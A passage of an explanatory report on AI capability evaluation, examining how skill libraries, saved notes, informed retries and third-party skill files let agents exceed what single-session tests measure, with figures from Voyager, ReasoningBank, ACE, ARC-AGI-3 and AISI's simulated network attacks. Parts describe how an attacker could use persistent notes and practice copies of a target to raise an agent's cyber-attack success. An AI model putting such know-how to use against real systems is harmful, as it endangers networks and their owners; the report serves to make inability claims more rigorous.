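Stored code can't make up for missing perception. Voyager received only text, so Wang and colleagues told it to avoid building tasks, whose results it couldn't check. In *VoyagerVision*, Smyth and Suglia (2025) gave it screenshots and a newer model, GPT-4o, and asked it to build simple structures such as walls and pyramids. It succeeded in 18 of 50 attempts. The researchers also rewrote the instructions to encourage building, so the screenshots may not explain the whole improvement. The critic, which checks whether a task succeeded, still misjudged some screenshots and accepted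 four pyramids when only two were correct. The original Voyager built a house when a person supplied the missing perception by describing what was wrong, and it could then have stored the code.

Poor execution can also limit how much agents gain from skills. In one GIMP task in Hu and colleagues' study, the agent had to make an image's background transparent. The system created three related skills for the task and repeatedly edited one, but the agent succeeded in only 2 of 35 rounds. Written instructions may not help an agent that can't reliably find or click the right control, although Hu and colleagues couldn't establish which part of the system was at fault.

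### An experiment to separate ability from effort

The clearest test would compare success rates at many different budgets. Let $S_0(B)$ be the success rate with an empty library and a budget of $B$ rounds, and $S_L(B)$ the rate with a full one. If the library only saves effort, there should be some factor $k$ for which

$$S_L(B) \approx S_0(kB).$$

The agent without a library then catches up when it gets $k$ times as many rounds. If its success rate instead levels off well below the other agent's, no matter how many rounds it gets, the library has added something the model can't practically find within a single task.

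In Voyager's new world, the average numbers of rounds suggest a $k$ of between 1.3 and 1.9, but the agent could complete those tasks even without the library. Testing it on the diamond tool would be more informative, given many more than three runs and a limit higher than 160 rounds. If the true success rate without a library were one in three, the chance of ten runs all failing would be less than 2%.

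A comparison of agents with and without a skill library needs some controls. The same model should write the skills and use them, so that no knowledge comes from elsewhere. The test tasks should not be ones used to make the skills, because a skill made from a task may contain its solution. A third agent should get an equally long library of irrelevant skills, in case the extra text alone changes how the model works. At least one version of the agent without a library should get as many extra rounds as were spent building the library.

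Lin and colleagues could run a simple version of this test with what they already have. They counted 28 tasks as zero because the agent had written no skills for them, but they didn't let it try those tasks with the 50 packages it had written for the others. If the agent solved some of them with the packages, and failed those same tasks without packages even on a much larger budget, its own library would have given it abilities it otherwise lacked.

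## How much agents gain from notes and other state kept outside the model

Voyager's library stores programs, but agents also keep plain text, such as facts about a project or lessons from a failed attempt. Researchers disagree about how much these notes extend what an agent can do beyond a single session and context window. As with skill libraries, the question is whether notes only save the agent effort or also let it do things it otherwise couldn't.

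Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes a disagreement over how serious a problem it is that language models can't keep learning. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called it a "huge huge problem" that nobody would solve within a few years, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought the problem might be easier to solve than it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, expected scaling up existing systems to give much the same result as human learning.

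Sceptics doubt that notes are enough, because the model has to reinterpret them each time and handles many interdependent facts poorly. Experiments can measure how much better an agent does with notes than without them, whether or not using notes counts as learning.

### How a note affects the next action

Two systems from 2023 introduced much of the basic design. In Generative Agents, 25 characters in a simulated town recorded what they observed and looked up the entries that were most recent, important and relevant. MemGPT let a model move text between its context window and outside storage, much as an operating system moves data between memory and disk. In Reflexion, also from 2023, agents that failed a task wrote down why before trying again.

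Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningBank*, describe a more recent design for agents that browse websites or fix software. It works in five steps:

1. The agent finishes a task. A language model reads the record of the attempt and judges whether it succeeded, without seeing the right answer.
2. The model writes several memory items, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a longer explanation. Successes supply strategies, and failures supply mistakes to avoid.
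3. The software adds the items to the store.
4. When a new task arrives, the software uses embeddings to find the most similar earlier tasks and retrieves their items.
5. The software adds those items to the system instruction, which is standing text that the model receives along with the task, so they can influence every action it chooses.

A lesson helps only if the model writes it down, the store keeps it, the search finds it and the model follows it. If each of these happens 90% of the time, the agent uses the lesson in about 66% of the cases where it would help.

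Other designs keep a single document. Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Cheatsheet*, have a model answer question $x_i$ with the help of the current document $M_i$. A second call to the model then rewrites the document:

$$y_i = \text{Gen}(x_i, M_i), \qquad M_{i+1} = \text{Cur}(M_i, x_i, y_i).$$

The weights stay the same. Another version retrieves the three most similar earlier questions and the model's answers to them, then updates the document before answering.

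Rewriting the whole document can delete most of its contents. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025, a different group from the Darwin Gödel Machine's) tested Dynamic Cheatsheet on AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps such as email by writing code. At step 60, the document had 18,282 tokens (the word fragments that models process) and accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model cut the document to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% that the agent scored with no memory.

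A design called ACE stores notes as separate bullet points and counts how often each one helped or did harm. One model call draws lessons from an attempt, and another turns them into new bullets. Ordinary software then merges these into the store, so one bad summary can't erase everything.

### How large the gains are

The three designs improve scores by very different amounts. In the table, "without notes" means an agent with an empty store. Where researchers tested it, that agent also had the same instructions as the agent with notes.

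| Design and model | Task | Without notes | With notes | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic Cheatsheet, GPT-4o | Game of 24 (arithmetic puzzle) | 19% | 99% | The model's own judgement |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | AIME 2020–2024 (school mathematics competition) | 30.1% | 40.6% | The model's own judgement |
| ACE, DeepSeek-V3.1 | AppWorld | 42.4% | 56.1% | Results of running code |
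| ReasoningBank, Gemini 2.5 Flash | WebArena (websites) | 40.5% | 48.8% | A model's judgement of each attempt |
| ReasoningBank, Gemini 2.5 Pro | SWE-bench Verified (software) | 54.0% | 57.4% | A model's judgement of each attempt |

The largest gain was in the Game of 24, in which the player has to combine four numbers to make 24. It came about because GPT-4o discovered early on that it could write a short program to try every combination, saved the program in its notes and reused it. With an empty memory, the model solved only 19% of the puzzles, even though its instructions explained how to write and run code. Testers could probably have achieved the same result without any memory by telling the model to write a search program.

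Better instructions also account for most of the improvement in mathematics. Suzgun and colleagues report that Claude's AIME score rose from 6.7% to 40.6%. With the new instructions and an empty memory, it reached 30.1%, so memory accounts for 10.5 of the 33.9 points gained.

The ACE result is harder to attribute to prompting. Zhang and colleagues started the agent with an empty store and let it learn from the test tasks in order, without the right answers. When the agent practised on separate training tasks beforehand, its final score rose to 59.5%.

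In another comparison, the agent learned only from those training tasks. Notes it wrote without the right answers raised its AppWorld score by 14.8 points, while filling its context window with demonstrations raised the score by 3.6. This weakens the assumption that demonstrations always teach a model more than its own attempts do. But an inability test would normally involve fine-tuning the model on demonstrations, which might help much more than only showing them in a prompt.

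Later methods may also learn faster. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) describes a system that improves how an agent writes its notes. The system reached higher accuracy than ACE on training tasks with 4.8 times fewer attempts. If a developer limited an agent to 150 tasks based on how fast it learned with the old method, that limit could be too high for the new one.

ReasoningBank produced smaller gains, raising the WebArena scores of three models by 4.6 to 8.3 percentage points. On the shopping tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 46.5% with notes from successes alone and 49.7% when it also had notes from failures. Agents can therefore learn something from failed attempts, although these agents also had many successes to learn from.

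Even with notes, agents rarely completed long tasks in unfamiliar domains. On Mind2Web, a set of tasks on many kinds of website, notes raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's success on individual steps in new domains from 31.9% to 36.6%, but the share of whole tasks it completed rose only from 1.0% to 1.6%.

Gains also depend on the model. GPT-4o-mini scored 16.7% on AIME 2024 with a plain prompt and 13.3% with the version of Dynamic Cheatsheet that retrieves old answers. Suzgun and colleagues think that small models produce too few correct solutions to fill a useful memory. The reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek R1 also gained little or inconsistently, partly because their solutions are long-winded, according to the researchers. ACE, however, did help the newer GPT-5.1. A claim that an agent cannot do something concerns tasks it always failed without notes, and none of these averages separates those tasks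 from ones it sometimes solved.

### Poor feedback and outdated notes

Some gains disappear when an agent can't tell whether it was right. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-V3.1 sorted terms in financial documents into 139 categories. It scored 70.7% without notes. With ACE's notes, it scored 76.7% if it was given the right answer after each item, but only 67.3% if it wasn't. In a second test, on financial calculations, ACE raised its score from 67.5% to 78.5% even without the right answers. This may be because the model can use clues from a failed calculation to correct itself, but can't always tell a wrong label from a right one.

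Feedback doesn't have to be perfect for notes to help. Ouyang and colleagues' judge was right about 72.7% of the time on the shopping tasks. When they simulated judges with accuracies between 70% and 90%, the agent's success rate hardly changed. ACE also scored higher than the model did without notes, except when the researchers made every update harmful.

A wrong rule that seems to apply everywhere probably does more damage than random mistakes. Suzgun and colleagues observed that errors often occur in groups of similar questions, so a faulty rule in memory can spoil many answers. Some wrong notes also keep an agent from discovering that they are wrong. One agent on the simulated island believed it couldn't stack blocks reliably, and an agent that believes this has little reason to try again.

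Notes can also become outdated. Suppose the web-hosting agent has saved the commands for recovering a server, and the manufacturer then changes the server's software. The agent retrieves the old commands because the task looks familiar, but they may fail or make things worse. A counter of harmful uses, like the one in ACE, would catch the problem only after the outdated note had caused harm. Benchmarks such as AppWorld and WebArena use controlled environments, so they are unlikely to show how often notes become outdated in ordinary work.

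All these problems reduce the average benefit of notes. A developer can take less reassurance from them about its best-equipped agents, because one customer's store may contain exactly what an agent needs even if another's is full of errors.

### Agents that keep state through long games

Games let researchers watch an agent accumulate knowledge over thousands of moves. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a benchmark of abstract, turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by experimenting. People can solve all of the games, and an agent's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people.

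Karten, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Harness*, built a game-playing agent that keeps its own system prompt, a memory of facts and possible rules, a set of Python skills, and helper agents for particular jobs. Periodically, and whenever the agent finishes a level or loses, a separate model call rereads the record of play and revises all four. Each memory has a confidence rating from 1 (an untested guess) to 5 (a rule the agent has confirmed repeatedly).

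The agent scored 20.54% on the 25 public games using Gemini 3.1 Pro, at a total cost of $774. Another agent, Hermes, scored 8.25% with the same model and cost $5,674. Hermes also had tools for saving memories and skills, but it used them in only about 13 of its 18,717 tool calls (0.07%) and kept rewriting similar programs instead. Testing an agent that has memory tools may therefore reveal little about what it could do if it used them well.

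Continual Harness scored higher than Hermes because it needed fewer actions, although it completed fewer levels (64 compared with 70). On the levels it completed, it averaged 1.48 times the human number of actions, while Hermes averaged 15.3 times. This suggests that its stored state mostly reduced the number of actions it needed. But the researchers stopped Continual Harness once it had used five times the human number of actions on a level, while Hermes could take up to 10,000 actions in total, so Continual Harness might have completed more levels if it had been allowed more actions.

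The same design played Pokémon Red and Emerald, starting with no memories or tools made for the games, and reached early to middle milestones. Karten and colleagues say that misleading evidence can distort the agent's understanding of a game during long runs. They want the agent to check its evidence more carefully before it saves a lesson, and say the design works best with strong models.

These agents started each ARC-AGI-3 game without prior information, so the results concern memory within a game. The island experiment, where agents did much better with 30 hours of notes than with empty files, is better evidence about memory built up over a longer period. But those agents were still on the same island, and many of their notes were about the island and its physics.

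### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness, or scaffold, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Provider Adapter harness uses context-management features designed by OpenAI. Astra could carry information forward with both harnesses, so the scores do not compare an agent with memory to one without it.

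| | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| What the model carries forward | Notes that it chooses to keep | Its private reasoning, with compaction (summarising) when the conversation gets long |
| For how long | Throughout one game | From one request to the next in a conversation |
| Can ARC Prize read it? | Yes | Not the private reasoning |
| Best score | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Cost of that run | $26,098 | $18,817 |
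| Score with reasoning effort set to "none" | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Neither ARC Prize's account of the result nor its testing policy describes anything carrying over from one game to the next. The 37-percentage-point gap therefore shows how much it matters which information a model keeps within a game, but it provides no evidence about memory across sessions or over months of deployment.

The extra points didn't come from more computation. The higher-scoring run cost less, and the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens across the combinations of game and reasoning setting that both harnesses solved. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, even though ARC Prize uses a single run for each score, because the Provider Adapter scored at least 96.7% at all six reasoning settings, while the Standard harness never scored above 62.7%.

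An earlier test suggests why the difference is so large. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examined the official harness as it was in July. That harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, though the model could still see its past moves and brief notes about them. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and summarised long conversations, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI ran this test on its own model, and it had trained its models to work with retained reasoning.

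Many people compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which made the improvement between models look larger than it was. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two scores came from different harnesses, and that TNW had made the same comparison in its own coverage.

For an inability claim, this gap counts as a failure of elicitation, so it belongs to $e$ in the earlier formula for the margin of safety, the ability that the test failed to bring out, rather than $g$, the gain after release. A developer that had tested Astra only with the Standard harness would have greatly underestimated it on the first day.

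The results also raise a problem for people who want agents to keep only readable text. At least on these games, the notes Astra chose to keep helped it less than its retained reasoning did. The notes weren't easy to read either, because Astra invented its own shorthand for each game. The entry "14+=(59,11)", for example, records the coordinates of the control that lengthens a particular mechanism, and an auditor would have to study the game to understand it.

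Companies that sell agent software have published tests in which agents use other agents' notes. In *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026), agents learn from one another's play on the 25 public games. Agno, the company that published the article, reports that notes from a stronger model raised a smaller model's score from 37.33 to 96.42. If the notes were about the same games the smaller model played, they may have contained the rules or even the solutions. Someone could similarly use an agent's notes to repeat an attack, but the result is little evidence of whether notes help with an unfamiliar target.

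Knowledge of one game can be useless in another. The Decoder describes a test with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a harness hand-built for it, and 0% on an unfamiliar game.

### Comparing agents at equal compute

Agents with notes often use more computing power because they have to write the notes and read them again. Two of the experiments partly correct for this. In one, Suzgun and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer each AIME 2024 question three times with an empty memory and took the most common answer. This scored 33.3%, compared with 50.0% for a single answer with notes. Three answers without notes come to about 1,480 tokens, and one answer with notes averaged 1,831, so the two methods used fairly similar amounts of computing power.

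But the competition has only 30 questions, so the difference is five questions. Taking the most common answer also hides rare successes. If a model gets a question right once in three tries, this method will usually count it as a failure, although a test of whether the model is unable to do something should count it as a success.

On the shopping tasks, Ouyang and colleagues found that an agent with memory scored 49.7% in a single attempt, while the best of five attempts without memory scored 42.2%. The five attempts used more computation than the single one, but the agent with memory had also benefited from the computation used on earlier tasks. The best-of-five score also depends on how well the system picks its best attempt.

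A fair comparison has to count the cost of creating the notes. Suppose one attempt without notes costs $B$, reading the notes adds $r$, and creating them costs $W$. If the agent uses the notes on $m$ later tasks, the cost per task is

$$B + r + \frac{W}{m}.$$

If an agent's notes took as much computing power to produce as 200 attempts, an agent without notes should get ten extra attempts per task when the first agent uses its notes on 20 tasks, but only a tenth of an extra attempt per task when it uses them on 2,000.

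For an inability claim, it makes sense to set $m$ to 1 and give the agent without notes all 200 extra attempts on every proxy task. A single success may be enough to cause harm, and an attacker who borrows an experienced agent doesn't have to do the work of building its notes. But when thousands of customers contribute to one store of notes, $W$ may be too large for any tester to match, and the developer would have to test the agent with those notes.

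The experiment should compare three agents with the same total budget. The first works in many short sessions and keeps only its notes between them. The second keeps nothing and spends its budget on repeated attempts at the target task. The third works on the target task in one long session, with its reasoning kept and old material summarised. If the second agent matches the first, the notes only save effort. If only the third matches the first, the notes mainly make up for the breaks between sessions. If neither matches the first, experience from other tasks has added something that more work on the target task can't easily replace.

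The notes should come only from other tasks, and an automatic checker should count successes. New ARC-AGI-3 games would suit this experiment if the first agent could bring notes from the public ones. Astra already scores too high to show much improvement, but GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the public games with its reasoning retained, which would leave enough room to see whether the notes help.

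## Retries that learn from failure compared with independent attempts

When an agent fails a proxy task, evaluators usually restart it with no memory of earlier attempts. A deployed agent can keep notes on what went wrong and use them when it tries again, so its twentieth attempt may be much better than its first. Some experiments have found large gains from using such notes. In others, agents did better when they started afresh than when they could see their earlier failures.

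### What repeated failures rule out

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may fail a task once and solve it the next time. Evaluators therefore run several attempts and often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

Pass@k is a better measure than the average success rate for testing a claim that an agent can't do something, because one success can be enough. An agent that breaks into a server in one attempt out of ten has an 88% chance of getting in at least once in twenty independent attempts.

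The formula applies to one task at a time. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance per attempt on half of the practice machines and no chance on the other half. Applying the formula to its average success rate of 10% gives a pass@10 of 65%. The true figure is 45%, because extra attempts don't help with the impossible machines.

If every attempt fails, evaluators can only rule out high values of $p$. The usual 95% bound is the success rate at which $n$ failures in a row would happen 5% of the time, so it solves $(1-p)^n = 0.05$. The last column of the table assumes that the true rate equals this bound.

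| Failures in a row | Highest plausible success rate | Chance of a success in 20 more attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | over 99% |
| 10 | 26% | over 99% |
| 20 | 14% | 95% |
| 100 | 3% | 45% |
| 300 | 1% | 18% |

Ten failures are therefore weak evidence of inability, even for an agent that never learns.

### When the success rate rises

An informed retry is a new attempt that uses what the agent learned from earlier failures at the same task. Let $p_t$ be the chance that attempt $t$ succeeds if all the earlier ones failed. The chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is then

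$$1 - (1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_k).$$

Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of succeeding on its first attempt. If that rate stays at 1%, it has about an 18% chance of succeeding at least once in twenty attempts. If the rate rises by one percentage point per attempt, reaching 20% on the last, the chance of at least one success is about 90%.

Independent test runs can't distinguish these two agents. Each run starts with an agent that has learned nothing, so the runs measure only $p_1$, which is 1% for both. Twenty such runs would probably all fail in either case. More runs would give a better estimate of $p_1$ but no information about $p_{20}$. If the first attempt had only a 0.1% chance of success and the rate then rose by one point with each attempt, all 300 independent runs would fail 74% of the time, while a series of 20 informed retries would produce at least one success 87% of the time.

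The success rate rises faster the more an agent learns from each failure. If only one of 100 possible ways into a server works, an agent that picks at random has an 18% chance of finding it in twenty attempts. Remembering which ones it has tried raises this only to 20%. But if each failure lets the agent rule out half of the remaining possibilities, for example because an error message reveals which kind of login the server accepts, it needs at most seven attempts.

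An operator can keep the agent's success rate at $p_1$ by clearing its notes after every attempt. That helps only if $p_1$ is low enough for the number of attempts the agent will make, since a thousand attempts at a 1% success rate would almost certainly include a success.

### Reflexion and attempts at self-correction

In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) tested informed retries on AlfWorld, a set of simulated household tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. If the agent kept repeating an action or took more than 30 actions, the software ended the trial. A language model then wrote a short reflection on what had gone wrong, and the agent started again with its last three reflections.

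In one task, the agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It found the mug but tried to use the lamp at the wrong desk. Its reflection recorded where the lamp was, and it succeeded on the second trial. Over 12 trials, the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks. A control agent that retried without reflections stopped improving after six or seven trials and finished 22 percentage points lower. The reflections therefore helped beyond the effect of extra trials, although some of them only recorded facts about one room.

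Reflection did not help on WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent had to find products that matched customers' requests. Shinn and colleagues stopped after four trials because the agent showed no sign of improvement and its reflections weren't useful. They concluded that the method fails on tasks that need highly varied exploration.

Reflexion could also lower scores when the agent had to judge its own work. On one set of Python problems, GPT-4 scored 80.1% with a single attempt and 77.1% with Reflexion. The agent checked its programs with tests it had written itself, and about 16% of the programs that passed were wrong. On 50 hard Rust programming problems, reflection without tests lowered the score from 60% to 52%.

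Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found the same weakness more generally when they asked models to review their answers and try again without outside feedback. GPT-4's score on school mathematics problems fell from 95.5% to 89.0% after two rounds. The models often couldn't tell whether an answer was right, and sometimes replaced a correct one. When the software checked each answer against the known one and stopped GPT-4 once it was right, the score rose to 97.5%. Huang and colleagues argue that such gains mean little in mathematics, because someone who already has the answer doesn't need the model.

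That objection is weaker for cyberattacks. An agent either gains access to a server or doesn't, so it can learn whether it succeeded without anyone knowing the solution beforehand. Cyberattacks may therefore be closer to the experiments with outside feedback than to those without it. Feedback on a plan for making a weapon comes much more slowly, and an agent that only writes text may get none.

### Comparisons with fresh attempts

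A retry informed by an earlier failure should be compared with a fresh attempt, because either one gives the agent an extra chance. Gu, De and colleagues (2026) compared the two on mathematics and programming problems in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*. When both methods produced the same number of solutions, independent attempts generally did better than successive attempts in which the model could see its earlier answers. The gap remained even when a perfect checker picked the best answer from each group, which is the relevant case for claims that a model can't solve a problem.

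Longer prompts didn't seem to explain the gap, because adding up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code barely changed Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy. But when models could see earlier answers, they reasoned less and their new answers were more alike. In one chain of eight attempts, Gemini 2.5 Pro submitted the same program three times.

Independent attempts had an advantage largely because the retries received poor feedback. Gu and colleagues first asked each model to answer again or review its work, or showed it errors from a few simple tests. When they also showed it errors from the hidden tests, retries matched independent attempts for two of the three models. They finished this work before September 2025, so it doesn't cover the latest models.

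Whether retries beat independent attempts can also depend on the number of attempts. *ReAPO* (2026) tested a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on problems from the AIME mathematics competition. It compared independent answers with pairs, in which the model could try again after a checker rejected its first answer. Independent answers did slightly better when the number of responses was small, but with more responses, the pairs matched the success rate of 2,048 independent answers using about 1.7 times fewer responses. A test with few attempts could therefore favour independent answers on a task where retries would do better with more attempts. The comparison counts responses, so it doesn't fully account for the longer prompts that retries require.

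*Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gains. It compares pass@5 with the success rate over five attempts when the model receives feedback after each failure and can see all its earlier attempts.

| Tasks and model | Five independent attempts | Five informed attempts | Feedback after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval Pro (programming), Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.8% | 61.7% | Only that the program failed |
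| The same | 35.8% | 97.5% | Details of up to two failed tests |
| HumanEval Pro, Qwen3 Coder Flash | 32.5% | 32.5% | Only that the program failed |
| The same | 32.5% | 45.8% | Details of up to two failed tests |
| Applying an unfamiliar system of rules, Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 70% | Detailed comments |
| HealthBench (medical advice), Qwen3 Max | 0% | 50% | Detailed comments |

The last two rows matter most for claims that an agent can't do a task. Evaluators who ran five independent attempts would have seen no successes on any of these tasks. The rules experiment had only ten tasks, but the HealthBench experiment had 60.

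Much of the feedback in these experiments drew on the grading criteria, which a real attacker wouldn't have. In one test by Yen and colleagues, a model that received comments from a critic that knew the criteria went on to meet 73.8% of the requirements its first answer had failed. The figure was 36.8% when the critic didn't know the criteria and 36.5% when the model made independent attempts. On those tasks, feedback helped only because it gave the model information it lacked.

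Some of this information was factual. In 15 of the 100 programming tasks, the hidden tests called a function whose name was not in the instructions. A fresh attempt could pass only by guessing the name, but the feedback could reveal it. On one such task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the name in the error report, renamed its function and passed on the second attempt. Yen and colleagues treated these tasks as defective and left them out of the programming scores above. But computer networks also contain many arbitrary names, and an intruder may have to learn them from error messages.

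On a set of tasks that required specialist knowledge, Claude Opus 4.7 solved half when it retried with feedback, while none of the six models solved more than about 14% through independent attempts. Retries also had a higher success rate for the same spending on the model, so higher model spending doesn't explain the gains on these tasks. This comparison left out the cost of writing the feedback.

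Across 26 combinations of model and benchmark, the improvement from four more independent attempts had almost no correlation (−0.08) with the improvement from four informed retries. The estimate is imprecise (95% interval −0.47 to 0.31), but it gives evaluators no basis for using one improvement to estimate the other.

Success rates rose less smoothly than in the invented example. Claude Opus 4.7 solved none of 30 specialist tasks on its first attempt. On the next four attempts it solved 5, 3, 6 and 1, or 17%, 12%, 27% and 6% of the tasks still unsolved before each attempt. The first feedback made a large difference, but the later rates went up and down, partly because the remaining tasks were harder.

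### AISI's simulated network attack

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can attack a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that this Anthropic model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026, and completed 22 steps on average. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint of the same model completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts.

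AISI was testing different weights, so the increase from three to six doesn't show that the agent learned from its attempts. The increase could also be chance, since two equally capable versions that succeeded nine times in twenty would differ by at least this much in more than a third of such tests. The newer checkpoint was probably better, though, because it also completed a second network attack that the earlier one never finished. Epoch AI describes the April version of the model as much stronger than an early internal one.

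AISI doesn't say in either post whether anything carried over between attempts. It reports the share of attempts that succeeded and the average number of steps, which is how evaluators normally summarise separate runs. If the runs were independent, 3 of 10 estimates how often an agent succeeds when it starts with no knowledge of the network, not how often it would succeed on a second attempt with notes from its first.

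Those notes could be valuable because a failed run that completes 22 steps has already found a way through most of the network. A second agent with a record of that route could spend most of its effort on the last ten steps. The notes would help only against the same network or a very similar one.

Each run also contains many smaller retries, because the agent can see that a command has failed and try another. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per run. Its paper *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that performance on two simulated networks rises with the logarithm of the computing power used, with no sign of a plateau at that limit. A later AISI analysis found that tests with a fixed budget can understate what agents can do. Ten runs of 100 million tokens use as much computing power as one run of a billion, but only the longer run lets the agent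 build on everything it has found.

### Why retries may help less in practice

An agent that remembers its failures can keep repairing a bad plan instead of trying a new one. Suppose one plan in ten works, and an agent picks a plan at random each time it starts fresh. Over twenty fresh starts, it has an 88% chance of picking a working plan at least once. If it instead keeps repairing its first plan, its chance of having a working plan stays at 10% however often it retries.

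Real models sometimes retry without using the feedback. In Yen and colleagues' programming tests, 48% of Qwen3 Coder Flash's retries were exact copies of its previous attempt, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never submitted a copy. Across several kinds of task, a language model judged that 22% of 842 revisions addressed none of the feedback. Other revisions fixed what the feedback mentioned but broke something that had worked.

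Varied attempts can avoid this trap, and *Scaling Test-time Compute for LLM Agents* (2025) describes using several language models to increase variety. An attacker can also combine the two approaches by starting afresh several times and letting the agent retry after each start. Weak results from informed retries alone therefore don't show the limit of what a persistent user could achieve.

When Yen and colleagues replaced an agent's history of earlier attempts with a summary, success fell by 14.4 percentage points on HealthBench but hardly changed on programming tasks. An agent that keeps only short notes between sessions may therefore gain less than one that can reread its full attempts.

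Real targets can also defend themselves. AISI's networks had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. A company might lock an account after five failed attempts. In the invented example, that limit would cut the improving agent's chance of success from 90% to 14%, compared with 5% for an agent that never improved. Defenders might also change a password or repair a flaw, making the agent's notes out of date. But an attacker can practise on a copy of the target's software, where nobody will lock the account, and then apply the lessons to the real target.

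### A test that would tell the patterns apart

Evaluators could give an agent twenty attempts at the same task, resetting the target after each one so that only the agent's notes carry over. They would save the notes after 5, 10 and 20 failures, then start 50 copies of the agent from each saved version and give each copy one attempt. Another 50 copies would each make one attempt without notes. If the agent succeeds in any of its original twenty attempts, that already disproves the claim that it cannot do the task.

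If the success rate stays at 1%, there is about a 60% chance that all 50 copies fail. If it has risen to 20%, about ten should succeed, and there is almost no chance that all 50 fail. The share of copies that succeed with notes from all 20 failures measures $p_{21}$ directly. Comparing early and late attempts across many tasks would be misleading, because agents solve the easy tasks first, so the late attempts are mostly on hard ones.

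Evaluators should repeat the procedure with several separate series of failures, since one agent may get stuck where another makes progress. The feedback should contain only information available from a real target, such as error messages, and never the grading criteria. As in the earlier comparison of agents with and without notes, both kinds of agent should get the same total amount of computing.

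A series in which every attempt fails counts as one observation. If ten series of twenty attempts all fail, 200 attempts in total, the chance that the next series would succeed could still be as high as 26%. Lowering that bound to 1% would take about 300 failed series, or 6,000 attempts. Evaluators can get an earlier warning by recording partial progress. An agent that completes 12 steps of a 32-step attack on its first attempt and 22 on its tenth is clearly improving, although it has never completed the attack.

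## Skill files, plug-ins and knowledge bases supplied from outside

Agents can use files written by other people as well as the notes and scripts they produce themselves. People disagree about whether a developer's claim that a model can't do something should cover what users and third parties add after release. One view is that the added file holds the capability, so its author is responsible for what it makes possible. Another is that people will use the model with such files, so a claim about realistic deployment has to assume that they exist.

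### How a skill file works

A skill file is usually a folder. It contains a text file called SKILL.md, which gives a name, a one-line description and a set of instructions, and it may also contain scripts, templates and reference documents. Anthropic's *Building agents with Skills* shows a folder for applying the company's brand, with a guide to slide decks and a script that applies a template. An agent uses such a folder in four steps:

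1. At the start of a session, the scaffold puts only the name and description of each installed skill into the context window.
2. The model compares the task with the descriptions and picks a skill that seems to fit.
3. The scaffold loads that skill's full instructions.
4. The agent opens the reference documents and runs the scripts as it needs them.

Anthropic calls this progressive disclosure, and it lets an agent have hundreds of skills available that take up little of its context window until a task calls for them. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined about 767,000 public skills and found that the median set of instructions was about 1,200 tokens long. Two hundred sets of that length would take up 240,000 tokens, while two hundred descriptions of 50 tokens each would take up 10,000.

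A plug-in connects the agent to other software so it can take new actions. A knowledge base is a collection of documents that the scaffold searches while the agent works, copying relevant passages into the context window. The examples below use the invented web-hosting agent.

| Addition | What it supplies | Example | What a test without it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill file | A method, sometimes with scripts | A procedure for finding a common misconfiguration | Success with a method the model would not have chosen |
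| Plug-in | Actions | A connection to a network scanner | Success once the agent can act on what it knows |
| Knowledge base | Facts | Manuals for every type of server the company owns | Success with facts missing from the weights |

The additions can also depend on one another. An agent cannot use a procedure that relies on a network scanner unless it has a scanner, so testing each addition separately could miss a capability that the agent gains only when it has both.

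### How the format spread

Anthropic introduced the Agent Skills format on 16 October 2025 and published it as an open standard on 18 December, according to its *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025). Li and colleagues had collected 37,000 skills by January 2026 and about two million a few months later. They removed duplicates within each source but not between sources, so the number of distinct skills is lower.

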